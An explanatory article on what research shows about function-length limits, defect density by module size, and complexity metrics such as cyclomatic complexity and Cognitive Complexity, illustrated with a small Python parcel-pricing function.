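# Function length, complexity metrics and review size limits: what research on reading code shows

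## What is being limited, and how understanding of code is measured

Limits on function length, code complexity and review size are rules that software teams adopt to keep programs readable for the people who must check and change them. Some are in style guides that programmers follow by hand, while others are enforced by automatic checkers that flag code exceeding a set number. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) cites estimates that developers spend 30 to 70 per cent of their working time understanding source code. The same rules now also apply to programs that AI systems write and people review. Whether a particular number is based on measurement or habit depends on what it limits and on what researchers recorded when they tested readers.

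### A ten-line function

The following function, in the programming language Python, works out the price of posting a parcel.

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express, member):
    # weight in kilograms, cost in euros
    cost = 5
    if weight > 20:
        cost = cost + 10
        if express:
            cost = cost * 2
    if member:
        cost = cost - 3
    return cost
```

Each row of text is one line of code (LOC). The second row is a comment, a note that the computer ignores, so the function has ten lines with the comment and nine without it. Published line counts vary because some researchers include comments and blank lines and others leave them out. A function is a named block of code that does one job whenever another part of the program calls it; Java programmers call it a method. Each `if` creates a branch, and the computer runs the indented lines beneath it only when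 the condition holds. The `if express` block is nested because it sits inside the `if weight > 20` block. Nesting depth is the number of control structures (branches or loops) that enclose a line, so the line that doubles the cost has a nesting depth of two.

Suppose the shop wants to charge double for every express parcel. The function doubles the price only when the parcel also weighs more than 20 kilograms, so a light express parcel costs 5 euros instead of 10. A programmer can repair this defect by moving the two express lines one step to the left, out of the weight block. The programmer then submits the edit as a change, which is the set of added, altered and deleted lines that a colleague reviews before the edit enters the shared program. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site, a change is called a pull request. The repaired function still has ten lines and three branches, but its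 greatest nesting depth has fallen from two to one, so length, branching and nesting can change separately even in a short function.

### Five limits

Advice on readable code often runs together five limits that count different things.

| Limit | What it counts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Function length | Lines in one function | Keep each unit small enough for a reader to take in whole |
| Complexity score | Branches, and in some scores nesting, in one function | Hold down the number of cases that a reader must follow and a tester must cover |
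| Change size | Lines submitted for review together | Let the reviewer see how all the edits fit together |
| Review rate | Lines read per hour | Give each line enough attention for defects to show |
| Daily total | Lines that one person reviews in a day | Stop tiredness from spoiling the later reviews |

Function length and complexity scores describe the code and are the same for every reader. Review rate and daily total describe a person's work, and change size depends on how the programmer divides the edits. If a reviewer receives 600 lines as four changes of 150 lines and spends half an hour on each, the review rate is 300 lines per hour and the daily total is 600. If the same code arrives as a single change and the review again takes two hours, the change size quadruples but the rate and total stay the same. These figures do not show whether the functions are 10 lines long or 200. Evidence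 for one limit therefore does not automatically support another. For example, proof that people misread long functions would not establish how much code a reviewer can check in an afternoon.

The usual argument for keeping units of code small is that people can hold and manipulate only a little information in working memory during a task. How quickly working memory fills also depends on the reader, because people chunk, or treat several items as one familiar unit. A practised programmer may read the last `if` in the parcel function and the line beneath it as "members' discount". *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) connects memory tests in programming research to work on chess by Simon and Chase, who showed that expert players easily memorise meaningful positions but are not good at memorising pieces placed at random.

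### Tasks and measures

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they give people code and a task that should require understanding it, and record their performance. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, treat the task and the measure as inseparable, since even an accurate record of performance on a trivial question reveals little about understanding.

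Four kinds of task recur, and the parcel function could be used in all of them. In an output-prediction task, a participant might work out what the function returns for a 25-kilogram express parcel from a member (27 euros). In a comprehension task, the participant might answer whether the express option affects light parcels. In a bug-finding task, the participant gets the intended prices and looks for where the code departs from them. In a modification task, the participant might add a surcharge on fragile goods.

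These tasks require different depths of understanding. Feitelson points out that a participant can predict a function's output by stepping through the instructions one at a time, without understanding what the function is for. Readers can also find some bugs by only skimming the code. Modifying code is the closest to real work, but the result also depends on designing and typing. Chin and Holmes (2026) note in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* that it is hard to say which part of such a task is comprehension.

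The measures fall into four main groups. Time is how long the participant takes. Correctness is how many answers are right, but Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, found that researchers use it for predicting an output, answering questions about behaviour and recalling parts of the text, which require different skills. A rating is the participant's own opinion of how hard the code was or how well they understood it. Bodily signals include eye movements, electrical activity in the brain and changes in its blood supply. Arvan and colleagues, who extended the counts of Wyrich's team to March 2026, list 80 studies that used correctness, 50 that used time, 37 that used ratings and 30 that used bodily signals, with many studies using more than one. Participants' opinions were the only measure in 9 of the 54 studies that Oliveira and colleagues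 reviewed.

*Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) describes an experiment with all four. Participants took an average of 12.2 seconds on code that contained a confusing construct and 11.2 seconds on clean code. Their brain signals also differed between 390 and 660 milliseconds after they first looked at the relevant spot. The extra second shows that something in the code took more effort, and the brain signal shows where in the text it was.

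### When two measures of the same code disagree

A programmer could remove the nesting from the original parcel rules by replacing the inner `if express` with a separate `if weight > 20 and express` below the weight block. The prices would stay the same. A reader might answer ten questions about this flat version, take 30 seconds on each, and get nine right. With the nested version, she might notice she is losing track, slow down to 45 seconds a question, and again get nine right. The two versions are equally hard when measured by correctness, even though she took 50% longer on the nested one. If the experimenter had limited her to 30 seconds a question, the difference would probably have shown up as errors instead.

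Readers do trade speed for accuracy. Chin and Holmes describe two studies by Scalabrino and colleagues in which professional developers took longer over the code than students did and also performed better. A long reading time can therefore reflect care as well as difficulty.

Time and errors may also depend on different features of code. Feitelson cites an experiment by Ajami and colleagues on loops, the instructions that make a computer repeat a step. Readers took a little longer with loops that counted down instead of up, and made more mistakes with loops that started or stopped at an unusual point. The suggested explanation is that readers slow down when code is difficult but make mistakes when it surprises them, because they see a familiar pattern, assume it ends in the usual way and move on at normal speed. Some researchers divide correctness by time to get a single score, but Feitelson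 advises against combining the two for code with misleading elements.

People's ratings of their own workload can differ from measurements of it. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students read Java code of roughly 30 to 70 lines, sometimes with an AI chatbot to consult. As they read, a small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and they pressed a button in reply. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking up more of a person's attention. The presses were 11.2 per cent slower with the chatbot, yet the students rated their workload no higher. Their quiz scores were close to the maximum with and without the chatbot, which left almost no room for a difference to appear, so the scores are weak evidence that the students understood the code equally well in both conditions.

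### Correlation and experiment

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0, where they show no consistent relation, to 1. Arvan and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares orderings, to find out which measures of code understanding can be trusted. Five experienced software engineers ranked eight Java methods from easiest to hardest over three rounds, in which they saw and discussed one another's reasons anonymously. Then 44 students worked on the same methods, and the researchers derived 14 measures from their performance.

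Ranking the methods by how long students took to predict their output gave nearly the same order as the engineers' ranking, with a correlation of 0.86. The two orders conflict on only about two of the 28 possible pairs of methods. Students' difficulty ratings matched the engineers' ranking less closely, with correlations of 0.50 for the difficulty of the code and 0.64 for the difficulty of the task. Correctness on questions about syntax alone, such as whether a certain name occurs in a condition, had a correlation of −0.37. The sample is small, all eight methods had between 18 and 22 lines, and only the five strongest correlations were statistically significant. The engineers' ranking was also a matter of opinion, though carefully considered. Timing an output question seems a good way to recover what senior engineers find hard, but the study doesn't establish whether their ranking predicts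 where people will make mistakes at work.

Chin and Holmes collected about 604,000 unmodified methods from 49 large projects in five programming languages and calculated the metrics that earlier researchers had linked to comprehension. The metrics correlated strongly with method length. A team that finds more trouble in functions with high complexity scores may therefore have found only that long functions give more trouble, because length may drive both the scores and the trouble. This problem is known as the size confound. The collection is useful because it contains real code of every length, but nobody observed anyone reading that code. Chin and Holmes argue that somebody must have understood it because code in professionally managed projects has passed review, but this relies heavily on reviewers having read it closely.

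An experimenter, by contrast, changes one feature and tries to keep everything else the same. Readers are randomly assigned the nested or the flat version of the parcel function, and if the nested group does worse by more than chance would explain, nesting is the likely cause. But flattening the function also made one of its conditions longer, so the two versions differ in more than nesting. Published experiments have the same problem. Tempero and colleagues compared code split into well-named smaller functions with unsplit code that had comments describing each block. The comments gave readers of both versions the same information, which Chin and Holmes suggest may help explain why splitting showed no benefit.

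Wyrich and colleagues collected 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019. Of these, 67 mainly tested whether some factor influences comprehension, and 28 mainly tested for correlations. In 69 of the studies, each participant saw every condition. This design cancels out differences in skill, but practice on earlier tasks can affect results on later ones, and only 45 of the 69 varied the task order to counter this. Another 25 studies compared separate groups, and only 6 of those balanced the groups by skill or experience.

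### Who took part, and what they read

Most of the evidence comes from students. Of the studies Wyrich and colleagues collected, 53.7 per cent tested only students, 9.5 per cent tested only professionals and 24.2 per cent mixed the two. The median study had 34 participants. The most common tasks ask for information about the code. Comprehension questions were used in 33 studies, while 26 had participants determine an output and 22 asked for a summary. Debugging tasks appear in 11 studies, and tasks that involve completing, extending or restructuring code appear in 8. Researchers wrote the code themselves in 38 studies, took it from open-source projects in 22 and used closed-source code from companies in only 3.

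How much the reliance on students matters depends on the question. Students are good enough for finding out which version of a function is harder if professionals have trouble with the same version. The work of Arvan and colleagues suggests that they do, since student timings agreed with engineers' rankings. Figures in seconds or lines per hour may not carry over from students to professionals, because Scalabrino and colleagues found that the reader's experience predicted comprehension better than any code feature they examined.

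The code used in these experiments is mostly short. Wyrich and colleagues give examples rather than a tally: one team used pieces of 3 to 24 lines, another aimed for 30 to 70, and a third considered 50 to 100 ideal. In Chin and Holmes's table of earlier work, most experiments used pieces of 2 to 73 lines, though one used a 252-line program and another a whole project. Experimenters also tend to keep length roughly constant so that it does not affect the comparison they care about, which prevents them from studying length itself. Such experiments can show that one way of writing a 30-line function is easier to read than another, but they are poorly suited to finding the length at which a function becomes too long. A session of about an hour with a few snippets also cannot show how well someone reviews a change across a dozen files at the end of a working day.

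## How long a function should be

Limits on function length differ by more than a factor of ten. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes, 2022) collects programmers' suggestions for the ideal method length, which include 5 to 15 lines, 50 lines, and 100 to 200 lines. At the time, Checkstyle, which checks Java code against style rules, allowed 150 lines by default. Older American military standards limited a module to 100 or 200 statements, according to *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000). Experiments on reading code rarely help choose between these limits, because the experimenters keep length roughly constant. Most of the evidence comes from records of defects and edits, with a few comparisons of split and unsplit code.

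### Short functions and deep functions

A programmer shortens a function by extracting part of it. She moves some lines into a new function and leaves a call in their place, which tells the computer to run the new function at that point. Inlining is the reverse step. The parcel function could become three functions:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express, member):
    cost = parcel_rate(weight, express)
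    return member_price(cost, member)

def parcel_rate(weight, express):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 20:
        cost = cost + 10
        if express:
            cost = cost * 2
    return cost

def member_price(cost, member):
    if member:
        return cost - 3
    return cost
```

Not counting comments and blank lines, the longest function has shrunk from nine lines to seven, while the whole program has grown from nine to 14. Someone who wants to know how the members' discount works can now read only `member_price`. But to find out why light express parcels are too cheap, a reader has to open `parcel_rate`, and might not think to, because the call passes `express` to a function whose name suggests it works out the rate.

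The best-known argument for splitting code into short functions is in *Clean Code*, a 2008 book by the programmer Robert Martin. It says that "functions should hardly ever be 20 lines long" and presents functions of two to four lines as a model. The computer scientist John Ousterhout argued against this in his book *A Philosophy of Software Design*. Ousterhout and Martin (2025) later debated the question in writing.

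Both men want to make code easier for later readers to understand. Martin asks whether a function does "one thing". If a programmer can extract a part that does less than the original function and give it a descriptive name, the original did more than one thing and the programmer should split it. The reader then sees names that describe the steps, and needs to look inside a step only when its details matter. Martin's example is a loop that goes through a list of employees, checks whether each one should be paid today, and pays those who should. Writing out the payroll arithmetic inside the loop would not make it easier to understand.

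Ousterhout bases his argument on how much a reader must keep in mind at once. To use a function, a reader needs to know its interface, meaning what to pass in, what comes back and what else changes. Ousterhout calls a function deep when it does a lot of work behind a simple interface, which saves the reader effort. As functions shrink, each one hides less while its interface stays the same size or grows, and at some point learning the interface takes as much effort as reading the code would have. He also warns of entanglement, where a reader cannot understand one function without reading another. Splitting entangled code spreads it over several places without reducing how much the reader must remember.

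They tested these ideas on `PrimeGenerator`, a program from *Clean Code* that lists prime numbers. Martin had split a single 30-line method into eight methods of three to seven lines each, 47 lines in all. One of them, `isMultipleOfNthPrimeFactor`, sounds like a simple yes-or-no test, but it also calls a method that changes a stored list. The program keeps a running multiple of each earlier prime and raises it until it reaches the number under test. It never lowers the multiple, so the test works only if the numbers arrive in increasing order. If another programmer reused the test on 15 and then on 9, the program would report 9 as prime. Nothing in the name or the calling method indicates this, and a reader has to combine code from several methods to discover it.

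When Ousterhout pointed out this hidden change, Martin conceded that he disliked it. He also conceded that he had struggled with his own names when he came back to the code after eighteen years, though he said he had struggled just as much with Ousterhout's rewrite. The two agreed that programmers can split code too far and that the first edition of *Clean Code* gives little guidance on how to notice this. They still disagree about which mistake is worse. Martin would rather split too much, since a programmer can always inline the pieces again. Ousterhout thinks that entanglement cancels all the benefit of splitting.

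A debate between two experienced authors about one program cannot establish how often each problem occurs. It does show that their dispute depends on whether a reader can safely trust a function's name without opening the function. Line count is a poor guide to that, since a reader can trust the name of the four-line `member_price` but not that of the three-line `isMultipleOfNthPrimeFactor`.

### Defects in small and large modules

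If short functions were safer, we would expect them to have fewer defects for their size. The usual measure is defect density, generally stated as the number of defects per thousand lines. Most of the older data describe modules, which are separately written parts of a program, but researchers have used the word for anything from a single routine to a package of many functions.

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, analysed errors from a satellite software project, and their paper appeared in a journal in 1984. The blog post *Optimal function length* (2023) reproduces their figures for this program of about 90,000 lines in the language Fortran:

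| Module length | Errors per 1,000 lines, all modules | Errors per 1,000 lines, only modules with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 lines | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| 51 to 100 lines | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| 101 to 150 lines | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| 151 to 200 lines | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Over 200 lines | 6.4 | 9.7 |

Error density in the smallest modules was two and a half times that in the largest, which Basili and Perricone called surprising. The right-hand column, which leaves out error-free modules, shows a much steeper fall for the same program. Leaving them out quadruples the density of the smallest group but raises that of the largest by only half, because even one error gives a short module a high density. Several later researchers left out error-free modules, which made small modules look worse than they were.

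Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection*, argued that fault density is lowest in medium-sized components and higher in small and large ones. El-Emam and colleagues report his best size as 200 to 400 lines in any programming language. Hatton attributed the higher fault density of large components to the limits of short-term memory, which in his account holds about five to nine items. When a component is too large to fit, he argued, the programmer must rely on long-term memory, where retrieval is less reliable, and so makes more mistakes.

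If human memory determined the best function size, that size should be about the same in every language. El-Emam and colleagues list earlier claims that the best size is 83 statements or 225 lines for Ada, 100 to 150 lines for Pascal and Fortran, 400 for an assembly language and 877 for Jovial. Languages differ in how much fits on a line, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold range. A seven-item memory limit is also hard to apply to 200 lines of text, because readers must be grouping the lines into chunks, and a chunk has no fixed length.

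The 225-line figure comes from Carol Withrow's 1990 study of a military communications system, and *Optimal function length* explains how she got it. Of the system's 362 Ada packages, 137 contained at least one error. Withrow excluded the rest and sorted the 137 into eight groups by size. The group of 52 packages between 159 and 251 lines long had the lowest error density, 1.8 errors per thousand lines. The optimum is therefore the lowest of eight averages, calculated without 62 per cent of the packages. An Ada package can also contain many functions, so the result would not apply to function length even if it were sound.

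### Why density falls as modules grow

Part of this pattern arises because defect density is calculated by dividing by length. Suppose every module in a program contains exactly two defects. A 20-line module then has 2 ÷ 20 × 1,000 = 100 defects per thousand lines, and a 200-line module has 2 ÷ 200 × 1,000 = 10. Density falls to a tenth even though length has no effect on the number of defects.

Defect density also falls with length whenever defects grow more slowly than length. If the number of defects *F* in a module of *L* lines is proportional to *L* raised to some power *b*, then density is proportional to *L* raised to the power *b* − 1. It falls when *b* is below 1, stays level when *b* is 1 and rises when *b* is above 1. Density can also follow a U-shaped curve while defects rise at every length. If *F* = 1 + *L*/100 + *L*²/40,000, modules of 20, 200 and 800 lines have about 1.2,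 4 and 25 defects, or about 60, 20 and 31 per thousand lines. Density is lowest at 200 lines, although the 200-line module has more than three times as many defects as the 20-line one.

El-Emam and colleagues illustrated this objection with medical data. Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of cigarettes smoked, but dividing the death rate by the number of packs smoked per day produces a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at about three-quarters of a pack. The curve wrongly suggests that light smokers should smoke more. They also cite a formula by Chayes, which shows that if defects and size are unrelated and vary equally widely relative to their averages, the division alone produces a correlation of about −0.7 between defect density and size.

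El-Emam and colleagues also report that Rosenberg ran simulations in which defect density and size were always negatively correlated, whatever relation he assumed between defects and size. This isn't true in general, because density would rise with length if defects grew with the square of length. They themselves limit this artefact of dividing by size to cases where defects grow no faster than in proportion to size.

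The smoking comparison is imperfect, however, because a programmer has a roughly fixed amount of code to divide among functions, while smokers don't share a fixed number of cigarettes. The size with the lowest density would therefore be the best one if the U-shaped curve showed what happens when someone divides the same code differently. But the curve compares different modules that do different jobs, and nobody split or merged them.

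A programmer might split the earlier 200-line module, which has two defects, into ten functions of 20 lines. If she moves the defective lines unchanged, the program still has two defects, and the new functions average 10 per thousand lines, the same as before. If she makes mistakes in connecting the pieces, such as passing values in the wrong order, the total might rise towards the 20 defects that the density of existing small modules would predict. If she notices and fixes one of the old defects while moving the code, the total drops to one. A survey of modules taken before the split would have produced the same falling curve in all three cases, so the curve cannot show whether splitting helps or harms. *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2020), whose model explains both the falling and the rising part of the U, lists the effect of merging or breaking up modules as something still to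 be studied.

Uneven testing could distort the curve too. Fenton and Neil, who called the U-shaped theory the Goldilocks Conjecture, described a team that builds a large module for a difficult problem and then tests it too little. The team finds few of the defects, so the recorded density is low even though the module is bad. El-Emam and colleagues reply that explaining defects found after release would require the opposite assumption, that the team tested large modules thoroughly. They add that several of the studies counted defects found both before and after release. The blog post *impact of function size on number of reported faults* (2020) suggests a simpler mechanism. Any given line of a short function is more likely to run, because fewer branches can skip it, so users are more likely to run into a mistake there. Users may never report a defect in a rarely used branch of a long function.

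### Is there a size at which trouble starts?

If Hatton's memory argument is right, the risk of a defect should stay about level while a component is small enough to fit in memory, and climb above that size. This prediction does not depend on density. El-Emam and colleagues looked for such a threshold in classes, which bundle functions with the data they share. In each of three systems, they recorded which classes contained a defect that had caused a failure in actual use. They found 53 such classes out of 83 in a C++ telecommunications system, 70 out of 174 in a C++ communications framework and 27 out of 69 in a Java word processor.

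They then fitted two statistical models to each system. In one, the probability that a class is defective rises steadily from the smallest class upwards. In the other, it stays level up to a threshold size and then rises. The threshold model never fitted significantly better. In the communications framework, the best-fitting threshold was three lines, the size of the smallest class, so there was no level stretch. The result was the same when they measured the size of the Java classes by number of functions.

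These results are less clear for the telecommunications system than for the framework, though El-Emam and colleagues call them unambiguous. In the telecommunications system, the best-fitting threshold was 671 statements, and chance would produce an improvement that large over the steady model about 13 times in 100. With 83 classes, the analysis could easily miss a real threshold. The three systems are still evidence against the sharp limit for all programmers that the memory argument implies. They provide no direct evidence about functions, since a class can be large because it has many short functions.

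Koru and colleagues measured how fast defects grow with size, instead of looking for a size at which they start to grow. In 2007 they reported that the defect-proneness of classes in the browser project Mozilla rose by 44 per cent each time size grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, a class ten times as long as another is about 2.3 times as defect-prone, so longer classes are riskier overall but less risky per line. The data in *Optimal function length* show the same trend. Defects grew roughly with the square root of length in a set of IBM modules and with length to the power 0.7 in Withrow's data, though both fits leave out the error-free modules.

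This slower growth is therefore probably not just an artifact of division, at least for classes and packages. Whether programmers should merge their code still depends on what causes it. If each class adds a few mistakes where it connects to others, merging classes would remove some. If long classes instead contain a lot of repetitive, easy code, merging two difficult short ones would gain nothing.

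### The 24-line limit

Chowdhury and colleagues sought a practical guideline for method length and arrived at 24 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. They traced the histories of 785,606 Java methods from 49 open-source projects, then removed methods that only read or set a value and methods less than two years old, leaving 520,874. They used only the first two years of each method's history so that older methods would not seem worse merely because they had existed longer. For each method, they recorded the number of revisions, three measures of how much text changed, and the number of edits whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix".

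Chowdhury and colleagues derived the 24-line limit from the lengths of the methods themselves, not from any of those outcomes. They weighted each method by its share of its project's code, gave every project equal weight, and found that methods of 24 lines or fewer held about 70 per cent of the code. The same procedure gives 36 lines at 80 per cent and 63 lines at 90 per cent. They argue that the limit is realistic because most methods already meet it, which is true, but choosing the limit this way guarantees that result.

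They then compared outcomes between the size groups. Methods of 25 to 36 lines had more revisions than methods of up to 24 lines, with a medium or large difference in 90 per cent of projects. For bug fixes, the difference was negligible in 39 per cent of projects, small in 57 per cent and medium in 4 per cent. They report that their keyword method for finding bug fixes is only about 80 per cent accurate.

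These comparisons count edits per method, not per line, so a 30-line method would show more edits than a five-line one even if every line in the program were equally likely to change. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the step from small to medium methods mattered more than the steps between the longer groups, and took this as support for drawing the line at 24. But their small group covers methods of one to 24 lines, so a typical member may be far shorter than 24 lines, while the next group covers only 25 to 36. Comparing methods of 20 to 24 lines with methods of 25 to 29 would have better tested whether anything changes at that point. The researchers acknowledge that other cut-offs might be more useful.

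Their comparison of split with unsplit code comes closer to the question Ousterhout and Martin were debating. They looked for pairs of short methods in which one was the other's only caller, and treated each pair as a longer method that somebody had split. They built larger groups the same way. They added up the edits to each group and compared the total with the edits to single methods of the same overall length. Across 23 projects with five outcome measures each, the split code did better in 84 of 115 comparisons, or 73 per cent.

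That slightly favours Martin. In 85 of the 115 comparisons the difference was negligible, and for bug fixes it was more than negligible in only two projects. Also, nobody randomly assigned code to be split or left whole. Programmers probably extract the parts that separate cleanly, such as `member_price`, and leave tangled code in one piece, so the split groups may have needed fewer edits because their tasks were easier to divide. The comparison is some evidence that splitting long methods does no general harm to maintenance, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a rule forces programmers to split code they would have left whole.

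### Watching people read extracted code

*Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same programs, using 32 participants new to Java. Each participant read eight small programs, four with the main calculation inlined and four with it extracted into a well-named method, and had to state what each program would output. The researchers recorded the time taken, the number of attempts and the participants' eye movements, including regressions, which are jumps back to text already passed.

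Participants spent 70 to 79 per cent less time on the relevant lines with the extracted version in two of the programs, and 108 to 167 per cent more in three others. Extraction helped with programs such as one that calculates a factorial (the product of all whole numbers up to a given one), where readers can learn what the loop is for from the method's name. It hurt with a program that calculates the area of a square, where the inlined version multiplies the side by itself in a single line, but readers of the extracted version have to look in another method to find the same multiplication.

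Ousterhout's distinction between deep and shallow functions would predict this pattern. A name that replaces a loop saves the reader some work, but one that replaces `side * side` saves almost none and adds a jump. The eye movements show that the jump adds work, because participants looked back and forth between the call and the method instead of trusting the name, even when it was accurate. An experienced reader might trust the name and read faster, but would then be more likely to be fooled by a misleading one like that in `PrimeGenerator`.

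The experiment used programs of about ten lines, so it covers only the low end of the range that line limits address. Da Costa and colleagues note that beginners may also use names less well than professionals do. Many of another 58 novices they surveyed preferred the extracted versions as more readable, but preferences did not always match performance in the experiment. A programmer's feeling that short methods read better is therefore weak evidence that they do. Names may account for much of what people like about short functions, and a comment can give the same information without making the reader jump to another function. That would fit with Tempero and colleagues' study, which found no benefit from splitting code compared with commenting it.

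### What a fixed limit can do

El-Emam and colleagues distinguish two uses of a size limit. The first is to define a safe range, so that a programmer who stays below the limit can expect few defects. This requires a threshold, which none of these studies has demonstrated. The second is to select code for closer inspection. A steady rise in risk is enough for this, because the longest code will be the riskiest wherever the team sets the limit.

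When a team uses a length limit to pick out code for extra checking, the choice of limit depends mostly on how much code it has time to check. In the Java projects that Chowdhury and colleagues measured, a limit of 24 lines flags methods that contain about 30 per cent of the code, a limit of 36 flags 20 per cent and a limit of 63 flags 10 per cent. A team with little time therefore has a good reason to choose 63 over 24, and the defect data provide no strong reason against it. There is even less evidence for a limit far below 24. Chowdhury and colleagues put all methods of up to 24 lines in one group, so their results cannot show whether a four-line method is better than a 20-line one, and the experiment by da Costa and colleagues suggests that extracting the smallest methods can slow readers down.

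A limit that blocks a change has a different effect from one that prompts a second look. A programmer with a 30-line function and a strict limit of 24 lines has to split the function even if there is no natural place to divide it, and the checker will accept two entangled halves just as it would two independent functions. `PrimeGenerator`, whose longest method has seven lines, would pass every limit discussed here except the two to four lines that *Clean Code* praises.

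## How complexity metrics are calculated, and what they add to counting lines

A length limit counts every line the same, whether it adds two numbers or opens a loop. McCabe (1976) argued in *A Complexity Measure* that such limits cannot keep code testable. At the time, IBM limited programs to 50 lines and the contractor TRW limited them to two pages. McCabe imagined a 50-line program of 25 consecutive branches, each of which the computer may run or skip. The program has 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible routes, and testers would never try more than a tiny share of them.

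Complexity metrics are meant to count what makes code hard to test or follow. They are useful to a team that already counts lines only if real functions differ as McCabe's example does, with some containing many decisions in a few lines and others hardly any. If most functions have about the same number of decisions per line, a complexity score is an indirect measure of length.

### Cyclomatic complexity

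McCabe's cyclomatic complexity is the number of basic paths through a program, the smallest set of routes from which all the others can be built by adding and subtracting. He could not count every route because a loop can repeat any number of times.

The calculation starts from a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of code that always runs from start to finish, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. With *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate graphs, cyclomatic complexity is *e* − *n* + 2*p*. A single function has one graph, so *p* is 1. These two functions describe the morning's work at a parcel depot:

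```python
def morning_nested(is_open, shelves):
    if is_open:
        for shelf in shelves:
            while shelf.has_space():
                shelf.add_parcel()

def morning_flat(is_open, shelves, van):
    if is_open:
        unlock_door()
    for shelf in shelves:
        shelf.tidy()
    while van.has_parcels():
        van.unload_one()
```

The nested function has five nodes: three tests (`if`, `for` and `while`), the line that adds a parcel, and the exit. Two edges leave each test, one for each result, and another leads from the line that adds a parcel back to the `while` test. With seven edges, the function's complexity is 7 − 5 + 2 = 4. The flat function has seven nodes (three tests, three actions and an exit) and nine edges, so its complexity is 9 − 7 + 2, which is also 4.

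McCabe showed that for code built from ordinary branches and loops, the score equals the number of decisions plus one, so programmers can count decisions instead of drawing the graph. When a condition joined two tests with `and`, he counted both, because the programmer could have written the tests as nested `if` statements. Lines without decisions add nothing to the score, so a function of 300 such lines scores 1.

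The score is the number of independent paths for testers to try. For `morning_nested`, they could try a closed depot, an open depot with no shelves, a full shelf, and a shelf with room for one parcel. This is a stricter standard than running all the code, since the first and last of those tests are enough to take every branch in both directions. McCabe called the score a minimum and warned that passing the tests does not prove a program correct.

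### Halstead volume

Halstead volume, from a 1977 book by Maurice Halstead, measures the size of code by its symbols instead of its lines. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `=` and `+`, and operands are the names and numbers they act on. *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure* (Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula as *N* × log₂ *η*, where *N* is the total number of operators and operands and *η* (eta) is the number of different ones. The logarithm is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to pick one of the *η* different symbols.

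The line `cost = cost + 10` has two operators and three operands, so *N* is 5. Its vocabulary is `=`, `+`, `cost` and `10`, so *η* is 4 and the volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10 bits. Repeating the line doubles the volume, while adding a similar line with new names more than doubles it. Nesting doesn't affect volume, so moving the express lines out of the weight block changes the price the parcel function calculates but not the function's volume, because the symbols stay the same.

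### Cognitive Complexity

Campbell (2023), in *Cognitive Complexity*, accepts cyclomatic complexity as a guide to testing but argues that it is a poor guide to how hard code is to understand. Campbell designed Cognitive Complexity at SonarSource, a company that makes automatic code checkers. It has three basic rules:

1. Add nothing for shorthand that readably condenses several statements into one, such as a call to a well-named function.
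2. Add one point for each break in the straight-line flow of the code, such as a branch or a loop.
3. When one such structure sits inside another, add a further point for each level of nesting.

In `morning_nested`, the `if` adds one point, the `for` adds two and the `while` adds three, for a total of 6. In `morning_flat`, each adds one, for a total of 3. When *k* structures are nested inside one another, they score *k*(*k* + 1)/2, while the same structures side by side score *k*. Their cyclomatic complexity is *k* + 1 either way. Lavazza and colleagues use a pair of functions with the same structure to show this difference between the metrics.

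Other details of the specification reflect Campbell's judgement of what readers find hard. An `else` adds one point however deep it is, because the reader has already worked out the `if`. A run of conditions joined by `and` adds one point however long it is, but changing from `and` to `or` adds another. Recursion, where a function calls itself, adds a point because even some experienced programmers find it difficult. Returning early from a function adds nothing, since it often makes code clearer.

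### Where the scores part

The table shows both metrics for the depot functions, three versions of the parcel function and a switch statement, which lists named cases and runs the one that matches. The line counts exclude comments and blank lines.

| Code | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `morning_nested` | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| `morning_flat` | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Parcel function, original | 9 | 4 | 4 |
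| Parcel function, flattened with `if weight > 20 and express` | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Parcel function, split into three | 14 | 6 in total | 4 in total |
| Switch over 12 delivery zones, two lines each | 26 | 12 | 1 |

The switch reverses the contrast between the depot functions. McCabe counted a choice among *N* cases as *N* − 1 decisions, so 12 zones give a cyclomatic complexity of 12. Campbell adds one point for the whole switch, reasoning that a reader can often take it in at a glance. A chain of `if` and `else if` takes more careful reading, because each condition may test something different. McCabe had also noticed the problem with large case statements, and let programmers exceed his limit when a function contained one.

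Flattening the parcel function improves neither metric. Removing a level of nesting saves a point of Cognitive Complexity, but the new `and` adds one back. Cyclomatic complexity rises because the function now tests the weight twice. Flattening code may therefore fail to improve its scores, whether or not it makes the code easier to read.

Splitting a function changes the totals in ways that have little to do with its logic. In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988), Shepperd pointed out that a program's total cyclomatic complexity grows by one for each new function, unless the split also removes duplicated code. He called it bizarre that dividing a program into simpler parts should make it more complex. Campbell's Cognitive Complexity avoids this by adding nothing for a new function, but a split can then lower the total. If a programmer moves the `while` loop of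 `morning_nested` into its own function, the loop no longer counts as nested, so total Cognitive Complexity falls from 6 to 4, while cyclomatic complexity rises from 4 to 5. The code does the same work, and a reader who can't trust the new function's name still has to follow all three structures.

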